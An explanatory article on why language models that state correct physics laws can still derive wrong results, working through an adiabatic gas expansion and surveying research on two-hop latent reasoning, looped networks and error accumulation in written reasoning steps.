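# Why language models that know the right facts can still derive the wrong result

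## Recalling a law and deriving a result from it

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They can supply many facts on request, including the laws and constants of physics, but deriving a new result from those facts is a different task. A model can state a law correctly, put the right numbers into it and still reach a wrong answer, perhaps because the law does not apply to the case or because one line of the working does not follow from the line before. A reference book can supply a missing fact, but it does little to help a solver who already has the right formula and applies it to the wrong case.

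### What a language model computes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words take one token each, whereas the twelve German words in the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy take 27.

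The probabilities come from a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers that then stay fixed while the model answers questions. Each token enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and the feedforward part, which works on each position separately. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), an American engineering college, describe both parts as adding their output to a running stream of numbers for each token. By the upper layers, the vector at the last token can therefore hold information from the whole question. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 48 layers and 30.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for any one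 token (*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, 2026). The largest models have trillions of parameters.

A forward pass, which is one run through all the network's layers, gives the probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the network produces a marker that ends the response. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model makes "Charles" likely on the first pass and "Darwin" likely on the second. The model produces remembered names, calculated numbers and guesses through this same process.

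The loop matters for derivations because the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it emits the next token. Every later pass can read the tokens already written. Chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, uses this to continue a derivation over many passes. Users first elicited it by putting worked examples in their prompts, but developers now train models to produce it by default. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Jurafsky and Martin describe training in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and its parameters are adjusted to make correct responses more probable. One of their sample problems, about feeding birds through a winter, has the answer 90 cups of seed, which a program can check without evaluating the reasoning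 that led to it.

A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Learning to complete "The square root of 4 is" teaches it a little arithmetic, in the same way that it learns the names of authors. When researchers write that a model "knows" a law, they usually mean only that it states the law correctly when asked directly.

### Recall, derivation and validity

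Factual recall means producing a stored fact, formula or constant with little or no transformation. A derivation is a sequence of steps, each of which must follow from the givens, known laws or earlier steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, based on how much a solver has to transform information to reach an answer. They count calculation, comparison and tracking a changing state as reasoning, along with inference in the ordinary sense. They treat recall and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, since most tasks need some of each.

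Where a task falls on the continuum from recall to derivation depends partly on who is solving it. A student who did the same exercise last week can remember the answer, and a model can in effect do the same if its training text contained it. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the student or model derived it. Wang and colleagues likewise object that benchmark scores cannot separate memorised knowledge from reasoning.

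A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever everything it rests on is true. Validity depends on how the statements are connected, not on whether those statements are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that if every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, then every toaster is a time machine. The step is valid, although the premises and the conclusion are false. An invalid step can start from true premises, as when someone concludes that the Earth is a basketball because both are round. An invalid step can also reach a true conclusion from a false premise, as in "whales are fish, so Paris is in France."

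A step in a derivation can be valid or invalid, and its premises and conclusion can each be true or false. Of the eight combinations, only a valid step from true premises to a false conclusion is impossible, because the definition of validity rules it out. So if a derivation reaches a false result from premises that are all true, at least one of its steps must be invalid. However, a true result does not show that the steps leading to it were valid, and a bad argument for a claim does not show that the claim is false.

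A scope condition is something that must be true of a situation for a law or theorem to apply to it. Nearly all physics formulas have scope conditions, and it is easy to remember the formula but forget the condition.

### A gas that doubles its volume

One mole of a monatomic ideal gas, which helium closely approximates, starts at 300 kelvin (K) and expands reversibly to twice its volume in an insulated cylinder. What is its final temperature, and how much work does it do on the piston?

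"Insulated" means no heat gets in or out. "Reversibly" means, among other things, that the gas expands so slowly that it stays in equilibrium throughout. *Adiabatic Processes for an Ideal Gas*, a textbook page from the University of Central Florida, illustrates such an expansion with a pile of sand on the piston and a hand that removes one grain at a time.

By the first law of thermodynamics, the change in the gas's internal energy equals the heat it takes in minus the work it does. The heat is zero. The internal energy of one mole of a monatomic ideal gas is (3/2)RT, where R is the gas constant and T the temperature, so for a very small expansion dV at pressure p:

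(3/2)R dT = −p dV

The ideal gas law gives p = RT/V for one mole. Substituting this and dividing both sides by RT leaves

(3/2) dT/T = −dV/V

and integrating shows that T × V^(2/3) stays constant during the expansion. UCF reaches the general form, in which T × V^(γ−1) is constant. Here γ is the ratio of the gas's heat capacity at constant pressure to that at constant volume, and it equals 5/3 for a monatomic gas. Doubling the volume therefore multiplies the temperature by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.630:

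T₂ = 300 × 0.630 ≈ 189 K

Since no heat came in, the work equals the internal energy the gas lost:

W = (3/2) × 8.314 × (300 − 189) ≈ 1,384 joules (J)

NIST's *2022 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Constants of Physics and Chemistry* (2024) lists R as 8.314462618… J per mole per kelvin. Using all those digits raises the work by about a tenth of a joule, so the value of R is not a source of error.

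Now suppose the solver remembers a different formula for the work an expanding gas does, W = nRT ln(V₂/V₁), where n is the number of moles. This is a true law. Herrera-Siklody derives it in *Work, Heat, and Internal Energy* by integrating p dV over the expansion, replacing p with nRT/V, and moving T outside the integral because a heat reservoir keeps the gas at one temperature. With n = 1, T = 300 K and a doubled volume, the formula gives 1,729 J.

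That answer is about 25 percent too high, though little about it looks wrong. The formula is real, R and the arithmetic are correct, and the result has the right units and a plausible size. But the formula's derivation moves T outside the integral, which requires T to be constant, and in the insulated cylinder T falls from 300 K to 189 K.

Checking the result against the first law reveals the error. If the gas had done 1,729 J of work while taking in no heat, it would have lost 1,729 J of internal energy and cooled by about 139 K, to roughly 161 K. But the formula is valid only if the gas stays at 300 K.

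The correct route also applies only under certain conditions, and insulation is just one of them. Suppose a membrane in an insulated container separates the same gas from a vacuum, and someone punctures the membrane. The gas doubles in volume, but it pushes against nothing, so it does no work and its final temperature is still 300 K. Someone who held T × V^(2/3) constant because the container is insulated would get a temperature 111 K too low.

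### Five faults

A model can get the piston problem wrong in several ways that need different remedies. Each row of the table below shows one fault, with everything else correct.

| Fault | What happens in the gas problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The solver cannot supply the internal energy or heat capacity of a monatomic gas | No answer, or a guess |
| Wrong fact | R appears as 8.134, with two digits swapped | 189 K and 1,354 J |
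| Violated scope condition | The constant-temperature formula goes into an insulated cylinder | 1,729 J |
| Slip in manipulation | The volume ratio is upside down when the solver works out T₂ | 476 K and −2,198 J |
| Unsupported step | "The gas expanded, so it cooled to 189 K" | 189 K and 1,384 J |

Only the unsupported step has the right result. It is still invalid, because the gas that rushes into a vacuum also expands but does not cool. A grader who checks only the final numbers would give it full marks.

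The faults are not always easy to tell apart. Suppose the solver uses 7/5 for γ, the value for a diatomic gas such as hydrogen at room temperature, and gets 227 K and 1,510 J. If the solver writes that monatomic gases have a ratio of 7/5, it has a wrong fact. If it correctly gives 7/5 as the ratio for diatomic gases but then uses it for helium, it has violated a scope condition. The numbers are the same in both cases, so one would have to read the working or ask the solver separately for the ratio to know which fault occurred.

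The step that gives the 1,729 J answer becomes valid if we add the premise "the temperature stays constant", but that premise is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some logicians would fill in certain arguments with unstated premises like this, and that the practice is controversial. A separate category for this kind of error is useful either way, because the false premise is about the particular gas in the problem, and no table of constants or list of laws would correct it.

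People who write physics exercises make these errors too. UCF correctly derives the law that T × V^(γ−1) stays constant when a gas expands slowly, reversibly and adiabatically (without exchanging heat). It then gives a final temperature of 84 K for a diatomic gas that starts at 80 K and doubles its volume in this way. The law on the same page gives about 61 K, and a gas that does work without taking in heat cannot end up warmer. UCF doesn't show its working, so a reader can tell that the answer is wrong but not which error produced it. Anyone who sees only a model's final answers has the same problem.

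*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), uses a broader category. It counts as a reasoning failure any response that departs significantly from the logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness one would expect. That breadth is sensible for a survey, but it groups all five faults together, so a model that had never encountered the gas constant would be classed with one that used it in the wrong formula. Song, Han and Goodman also make the useful point that performance can look adequate and then change with small variations in the task. One correct solution to the piston problem would not show that a model can also solve the membrane problem.

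When a language model has the relevant facts right but still derives a wrong result, where does the derivation go wrong, and does the problem go away as models improve? Today's models have proved theorems that had long been open, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports average scores of 84.8 to 94.6 percent on questions from public physics benchmarks, after experts removed flawed questions and corrected the grading. Failures on problems as simple as the piston are mostly in the past, and the errors that still matter tend to occur in longer and less familiar work.

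## How a network combines two facts without writing anything down

Suppose someone asks a model for the heat-capacity ratio of the element with atomic number 2. The model has to identify the element as helium, then recall that helium's ratio is 5/3. It may write "helium" before giving the ratio. If it answers immediately, the network has to make both lookups before it produces the first token of the answer. Researchers call it latent reasoning when a network combines facts without writing any intermediate step.

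Each lookup is called a hop, and the intermediate answer that links one hop to the next, here helium, is called the bridge entity. A model can answer both halves of such a question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. The share of cases in which this happens is called the compositionality gap. Many experiments study this failure because it is about the simplest example of correct recall followed by a wrong result. Nearly all of them use facts about people and places instead of gases, because those facts are easy to collect or invent by the thousand.

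### Looking up one fact

The basic account of how a model looks up a single fact comes from research in 2022 and 2023 on models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are tiny by today's standards. An example of such a lookup is completing the prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

The name takes more than one token, so attention in the early layers carries information from its first part to its last, and the vector at "Wonder" comes to represent the singer. In a step called enrichment, the feedforward parts of the early and middle layers then add the singer's attributes to that vector, such as profession, nationality and family. Meanwhile, the vector at "is", the last position, gains information from the earlier words that the answer should be a mother. In later layers, attention takes the relevant attribute from the "Wonder" position and adds it to the vector at "is", which the network uses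 to calculate the probabilities for the next token.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports tests of this account. When attention's output ranked an attribute first, it ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting one attribute from many and not just copying the most prominent one. In another test, when researchers replaced the subject's vector with versions from earlier layers, where enrichment was incomplete, attention extracted the attribute up to 50 percent less often.

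The selection is a sum of several contributions. Attention consists of many heads, each with its own pattern of where to read. For prompts about which sport an athlete plays, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) distinguishes heads that read mostly from the athlete's name, mostly from the words about sport, or from both. The heads that read from the words about sport raise the scores of a range of sports without favouring the right one. The heads that read from the name sometimes raise the scores of attributes unrelated to the question. The right sport scores highest because it receives contributions from both sides.

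For a two-hop question, it matters which layers store the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) summarises earlier work as finding that facts are stored mostly in the feedforward parts of a few neighbouring layers. A forward pass goes through each layer once, from bottom to top, so these layers can supply a fact only if the vector needed to retrieve it has formed by the time the pass reaches them.

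### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a trace of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completing the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin, and the bridge entity is Texas. The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly some features inside a network raise or lower others. A feature is a pattern of activity that goes with a recognisable concept.

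In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In parallel, the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capital cities in general. Together the two groups make "Austin" likely, much as the two kinds of heads do in a single lookup. The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so a two-hop route and a memorized association both contributed to the answer.

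An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which imitates the original using parts that are easier to interpret, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, Claude completed the sentence with "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the network used the bridge entity and did not merely represent it. The graph did not explain why attention read from one position rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later developed a method for explaining that and added the results to attribution graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

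One trace of a very familiar fact cannot show how often a network takes the two-hop route. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had looked for that route a year earlier in three sizes of LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, 2024). They used 45,595 prompts and tested each hop separately.

To test the first hop, they compared prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with versions that named a different song. Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", so a network that works out whom the description refers to should represent his name more strongly in the original prompt. At the best layer, this happened for 71 percent of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model, 72 percent in the 13-billion model and 78 percent in the 70-billion model. Chance would give 50 percent.

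For the second hop, they nudged the internal vector in the direction that strengthened Stevie Wonder's name and checked whether the model's output moved towards its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64, 65 and 61 percent of cases. The larger models were better at finding the bridge entity but no better at using it.

These percentages count small shifts in probability at a single layer and are not accuracies. Yang and colleagues expect them to understate what the models can do, because a network could combine the facts in other ways. The percentages are also averages, and results vary widely between kinds of question. When a prompt identified a country by its anthem and asked for its president, the figures for the second hop were 84, 89 and 82 percent.

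### A second lookup that comes too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the second hop is weak because the first can finish too late. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the network has to turn "the performer of Imagine" into John Lennon and then look up Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono. Suppose the fact about his spouse is stored in layers 8 to 12. If the prompt names Lennon, his vector is ready before layer 8 and the lookup works. If the network identifies him only at layer 15, the computation has already passed the layers that store the fact and cannot go back to them.

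To find out when each entity emerges, Biran and colleagues took a vector from one layer and inserted it into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. If the model then wrote "John Lennon", they counted the bridge entity as present. They studied six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They compared successes with failures in which the model answered each half of the question correctly when asked separately.

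They could read the bridge entity from the end of the description in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right. In the 32-layer version of LLaMA 3, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model then answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The final answer emerged at the last position some layers later. But in two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes, so its late appearance cannot explain all the failures.

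Biran and colleagues tested this more directly with back-patching. They recorded a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at an earlier layer, so that the network could process it through the layers in between. Some choice of layers produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions. The missing fact was evidently in the network, in layers that the original pass had used too soon. These percentages are generous because a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs. They do not present back-patching as a practical remedy, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

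### Answers that need no bridge

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. One standard example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to retrieve her birth year, 1984, and then the country that hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, her name often appears near "United States", and the United States is a common answer to questions about countries, so a model could give the right answer without retrieving the year.

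Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove questions of this kind. They started with about 100,000 questions and discarded any whose first entity and answer appeared together in even one of 4.8 billion documents. These documents stood in for the training text of commercial models, which is mostly secret. They also dropped questions that a model could answer from only part of the wording. By their criteria, 85 percent of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

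They gave their final test of 7,232 questions to 41 models. They scored a model on a question only if it knew both single facts and answered without writing the bridge entity. The best models of 2024 answered over 80 percent of questions correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5 or 6 percent when it was a year.

The result for countries shows that latent two-hop reasoning can occur without help from obvious shortcuts. However, only 166 questions with a country as the bridge entity remained after filtering, compared with 6,975 with a year, so an overall average would mostly reflect performance on years. Yang, Kassner and their co-workers also found that the networks formed a recognisable internal representation of the bridge entity more often for the kinds of question they answered well. The failures with years therefore seem to begin at the first hop.

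### Teaching models invented facts

No filter can guarantee that an answer was absent from a model's training data, but using invented facts avoids this problem. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models on these facts, including GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3 8B. They phrased each question and answer in 30 ways to help the models learn the facts.

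For 450 of the chains, the training text also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so training encouraged the models to learn how to combine the facts. Balesni and colleagues tested the models on the other 243 chains, for which the training text included only the two single facts. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance, and they gave the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

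The order in which the layers store the facts does not explain this failure. If each fact were stored at a random layer, the first would be in a lower layer than the second about half the time, and a model with no other difficulty would get about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training one group of layers on the first facts and a higher group on the second, but accuracy stayed at chance. Rewarding the network for representing the bridge entity at a middle layer did not help either. The network learned to represent it there for the training chains but not for the test chains.

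The models did answer some two-hop questions directly when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document, or when one of the two facts was real. In the second case, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had already learned during pretraining who created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact over 99 percent of the time and the real one about 65 percent of the time, and it answered about 20 percent of the combined questions. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered roughly 64 percent, so it managed about a third of what its recall allowed. No training text could have contained the answers, so this is some of the cleanest evidence that a pretrained language model can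 combine separately learned facts internally.

Models can fail to combine two facts even when the prompt supplies both, which should be easier because the network does not have to retrieve them from its parameters. Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions about invented people when given the facts in the prompt, but *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can fail at simple problems of this kind. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a stricter test on models pretrained from scratch. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only transformers (the standard kind of language model) with 8 billion parameters did better, at about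 50 percent after training on a trillion tokens, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. So storage in the wrong layers cannot fully explain these failures, although the models in this test are far smaller than the leading ones and were not trained to write out steps.

### Learning each fact twice

A network that passes through its layers once could get around the problem of order by storing every fact twice, in a lower layer for the first hop and in a higher layer for the second. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested for this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* by measuring how much information small networks had to store. They relied on an earlier finding that a fully trained transformer holds about two bits of factual information per parameter.

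Their questions had the form "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" and concerned up to 250,000 invented people with 17 relations each. Take the smallest case, with 1,000 people. Picking out one person from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a table of everyone's 17 relations takes 1,000 × 17 × 10 = 170,000 bits. A network that could use the same table for both hops would need no more than that. With two copies it would need 340,000 bits. If it memorised the answer to every two-hop question separately, it would need 1,000 × 17 × 17 × 10, or about 2.9 million. At two bits per parameter, these amounts call for networks of about 85,000, 170,000 and 1.4 million parameters. (The calculation leaves out the people's names and a few other details.)

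The networks' performance fitted the two-copy hypothesis far better than the other hypotheses. When the networks wrote out the bridge entity before answering, the measurements were closer to the single-copy hypothesis. On its own, this evidence is fairly weak, because Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter for single facts in their own networks, and the results did not fit a line neatly.

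They also tested the idea by leaving some two-hop questions out of training, and those results were much clearer. A network could answer a two-hop question it had never seen if each fact in the question had appeared in the same position, first or second, in other two-hop questions. If a fact had never appeared as a second hop, the network could not use it as one, even though it had learned the fact from single-hop questions. This is expected if each position has its own copy of the facts.

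Johnston and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activations, to recover the bridge entity. The probes worked no better on networks that appeared to combine facts than on networks that had memorised the answers, so the test did not support the hypothesis. A negative probe result is therefore poor evidence against a network having reasoned through a bridge entity.

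### What the training text has to contain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the two positions more carefully. They trained an 8-layer network on 40,000 facts about 2,000 symbolic entities. For 95 percent of the facts, the training data also included two-hop questions that used them. The other 5 percent appeared only as single facts.

The network learned to answer new questions in which both facts came from the first group. Later in training, it also began to answer questions in which only the second fact came from that group. But when it had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained, whether or not the first fact had appeared in other questions.

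Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn to do. When a network learns "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" as a single fact, the lower layers produce a representation of Ono by the middle of the network, and the upper layers only have to convert it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers produce a representation of Lennon, and the upper layers have to look up his spouse, which they were never trained to do with this fact. In support, Zhang and colleagues showed that a linear formula could predict the final vector from the middle one almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to look up the second fact. Accuracy improved substantially when extra training gave the upper layers the missing facts in the form they needed.

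Experiments in ordinary language give much the same result as experiments with symbols. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained small networks on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Without further help, the networks correctly answered 97 percent of single-hop questions and about 1 percent of two-hop questions.

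For some of the people, Karmim and colleagues then added sentences that combined two facts. Sentences that named the bridge entity, such as "Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, who was born in June", did not help by themselves. Sentences that left it out, such as "Zinedine's closest friend was born in June", raised two-hop accuracy for those people to 54 percent, and the best mixture of formats reached 76 percent. For people who had never appeared in such a sentence, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent under every condition. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

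Even when networks do learn to combine familiar facts, longer chains require much more training data and more layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on questions about 500 invented people with 20 relations. Three-hop questions needed ten times as many training examples as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions needed a hundred times as many. The main cause was the number of possible combinations of relations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When the first two relations in the four-hop questions were fixed, the two-hop amount of training was enough. The number of layers required also grew in proportion to the number of hops, which would be expected if each lookup has to happen in a later layer than the one before it.

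### Running the same layers twice

If the error arises because each layer runs only once, an obvious remedy is to run the layers again. A looped network does this by feeding the output of its layers back into the first one, so the second pass can use every fact the first pass could. Back-patching did roughly the same thing manually, but a looped network is trained with the loop in place.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary networks on the hard case, where neither fact had appeared in a two-hop training question. An ordinary network with the same total computation never scored above zero. A four-layer network that ran through its layers twice learned to answer such questions, and one that ran through them four times learned in fewer than a third as many rounds of training. The ability appeared long after the networks had memorised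 their training questions.

Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their eight separate layers with four looped ones. The table shows how accuracy changed for each kind of test question.

| Facts that had appeared in two-hop training questions | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Second only | Improves late in training | 97% |
| First only | Near chance | 97% |
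| Neither | Near chance | 84% |

A looped network of the same type reached 79 percent on sentences built from real Wikidata facts when only the first fact had appeared in a two-hop question, and 66 percent when neither had.

A loop alone is not always enough to combine two facts. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with two groups of entities that had no members in common, and gave two-hop training questions about only one group. A plain looped network scored 71.1 percent on new questions about that group and 8.3 percent on questions about the other. It did poorly on the other group even though it could recall any fact in a single pass and, after the first pass, assigned the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both groups.

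Fu and colleagues traced the failure to the vector that represented the bridge entity when it reached the second pass. The bottom layers learn to work with token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. The vector from the first pass pointed in a rather different direction from the same entity's embedding, with a similarity of about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. Balesni and colleagues had already speculated in 2024 that a vector suited to outputting an entity's name may not be suited to looking up facts about that entity.

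Fu and colleagues mixed the embedding of the most probable entity into the vector between the two passes, without retraining the network. Giving the embedding a weight of 10 percent raised the second group's accuracy from 8.3 to 25.9 percent, and with equal weights, accuracy approached 100 percent for both groups. Their DiscoLoop design builds this mixing into the network, so the second pass starts from an input close to the one it would have received if the model had written down the bridge entity.

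More passes also allow longer chains, up to a point. Kohli and colleagues trained looped networks on questions of up to 12 hops, and the best could answer questions of up to 19 hops when given extra passes. Beyond a certain number, further passes made the networks less confident in the right answer, a problem known as overthinking. The networks were already less confident on questions with more hops, so they had less room for this loss.

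### From invented facts to natural ones

Experiments with invented facts are most useful for proving that a model can do something. When a model correctly names the creator of an invented person's favourite programming language, it cannot have remembered the answer. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may come from the way the experimenters taught the facts. Balesni and colleagues caution against both crediting a model with reasoning when it has remembered an answer and declaring it incapable because it failed an artificial experiment.

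Models may also store natural and invented facts differently. A natural fact appears in many documents, alongside different information and in different roles, whereas Balesni and colleagues' invented facts appeared only in paraphrased questions and answers. There is some evidence that the difference is not too great. With both kinds of fact, models that learn "A is B" often fail to answer questions that give B and ask for A.

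Balesni and colleagues could not explain why models combined an invented fact with a real one but did not combine two invented facts. In the successful cases, the real fact was about a programming language or a country and was always the second hop. The 2026 experiments suggest that models could use it there because pretraining text had probably prepared their upper layers to do so. This could also explain the gap between countries and years, since people often write about a country after identifying it indirectly but seldom do so with a year. Both explanations extrapolate from small networks, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Karmim and colleagues tested them on large pretrained models.

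Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that naturally occur near each other in long documents could replace sentences that combine them. This matters for physics because textbooks discuss helium, monatomic gases and the ratio 5/3 in the same few pages, so a model has probably had plenty of practice connecting them. A property of an obscure compound that appears only in a data table is more like one of the invented people whom no sentence connected to anyone else.

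## Written steps and the accumulation of errors

When a model writes "helium" before giving a heat-capacity ratio, it splits a two-hop question into two single lookups. The word enters the bottom of the network as an ordinary token, so the second lookup can use every layer, including those the first lookup already went through. Calculations benefit in the same way, because once a model has written that the gas in the piston problem ends at about 189 K, the network does not have to compute both the temperature and the work in one pass.

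Written steps make long derivations possible, but each step can introduce an error, and a wrong result enters the network as easily as a correct one. If the model had written 198 K, the work would have come out as 1,272 J instead of 1,384 J even if every later step were valid.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Because a network has a fixed number of layers, a longer question gives it more positions to process at once but no more operations in sequence. It can handle long inputs only if it can do most of the work in parallel.

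William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used complexity theory, the study of what resources a problem requires, to show that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. It includes adding up a list of numbers, but probably not keeping track of five cups through a long series of swaps, although nobody has proved this.

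Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer can follow the cups by writing a chain of thought that records their order after each swap, if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the question. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, the transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most practical calculations. These theorems describe idealised networks with suitable parameters, and training may not find those parameters.

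In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that a fixed depth can handle, adding numbers looked up in a list, and on one that most theorists think it cannot handle for inputs of arbitrary length, multiplying a series of 2-by-2 matrices. Without written steps, four models with between 27 billion and about a trillion parameters could not reliably add more than six numbers, and no model tested could multiply even two matrices. The theory does not explain failures on inputs this short, because its limits apply only when inputs can grow indefinitely.

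Writing out the steps greatly improved performance on both tasks. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model based on it, managed over 100.

A chain of thought also uses more computation than a direct answer, and the extra computation alone might explain the higher accuracy. To test this, Sinha and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model answer directly many times, until it had produced as many tokens as a chain of thought would take, and then used the most common answer. Accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below what the same model achieved with a chain of thought. At least on this task, later computation had to build on earlier results.

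### The chance of an error-free run

Suppose each step of a derivation is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake. Then a derivation of n steps is free of errors with probability p^n. If p is 0.95, a derivation of 20 steps is free of errors 36 percent of the time.

The same formula gives the horizon length, the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls below a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

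H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. The table shows the results for four levels of step accuracy.

| Step accuracy | Chance that 20 steps are all correct | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 steps | 3 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 steps | 106 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 6,932 steps | 1,054 steps |

When step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50 percent horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p) steps, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can go ten times as far. A test made up of single steps would record that improvement, from 0.99 to 0.999, as a gain of less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues call this the illusion of diminishing returns. Each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last, from 0.99 to 0.995 and then to 0.9975. They point out that this could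 reconcile slow progress on short tests with the evaluator METR's 2025 finding that the length of software tasks leading models could complete was doubling every seven months.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same arithmetic and similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, where one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it.) For any p below 1, p^n approaches zero as n grows. But actual derivations end, and a model with a step accuracy of 0.9999 has an even chance of completing almost 7,000 steps without an error. A 50 percent horizon is convenient for comparing models, but few people would rely on a proof with a 50 percent chance of containing an error.

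### Uneven steps, clustered errors and repairs

Real derivations do not fit the model's assumptions very well, partly because their steps are not equally difficult. The piston problem has several lines of routine algebra and one decision about which law applies, and a language model that is excellent at algebra can still get that decision wrong every time.

A model's average step accuracy does not by itself determine how often it gets a whole derivation right, because errors tend to cluster. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of steps right in 20-step derivations. If its errors are independent, about 36 percent of its derivations will be free of errors. But if it gets nine problems in ten entirely right, and misunderstands the tenth and gets half the steps wrong, its step accuracy is still 95 percent, while 90 percent of its derivations are free of errors.

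The assumption that models never correct themselves is the least realistic, since reasoning models often go back and change an earlier line. Suppose a model finds and fixes a share c of its errors before anything else depends on them. The uncorrected error rate then falls from 1 − p to (1 − p) × (1 − c). With p at 0.99 and c at 0.9, the 50 percent horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as if the model had made a tenth as many errors in the first place.

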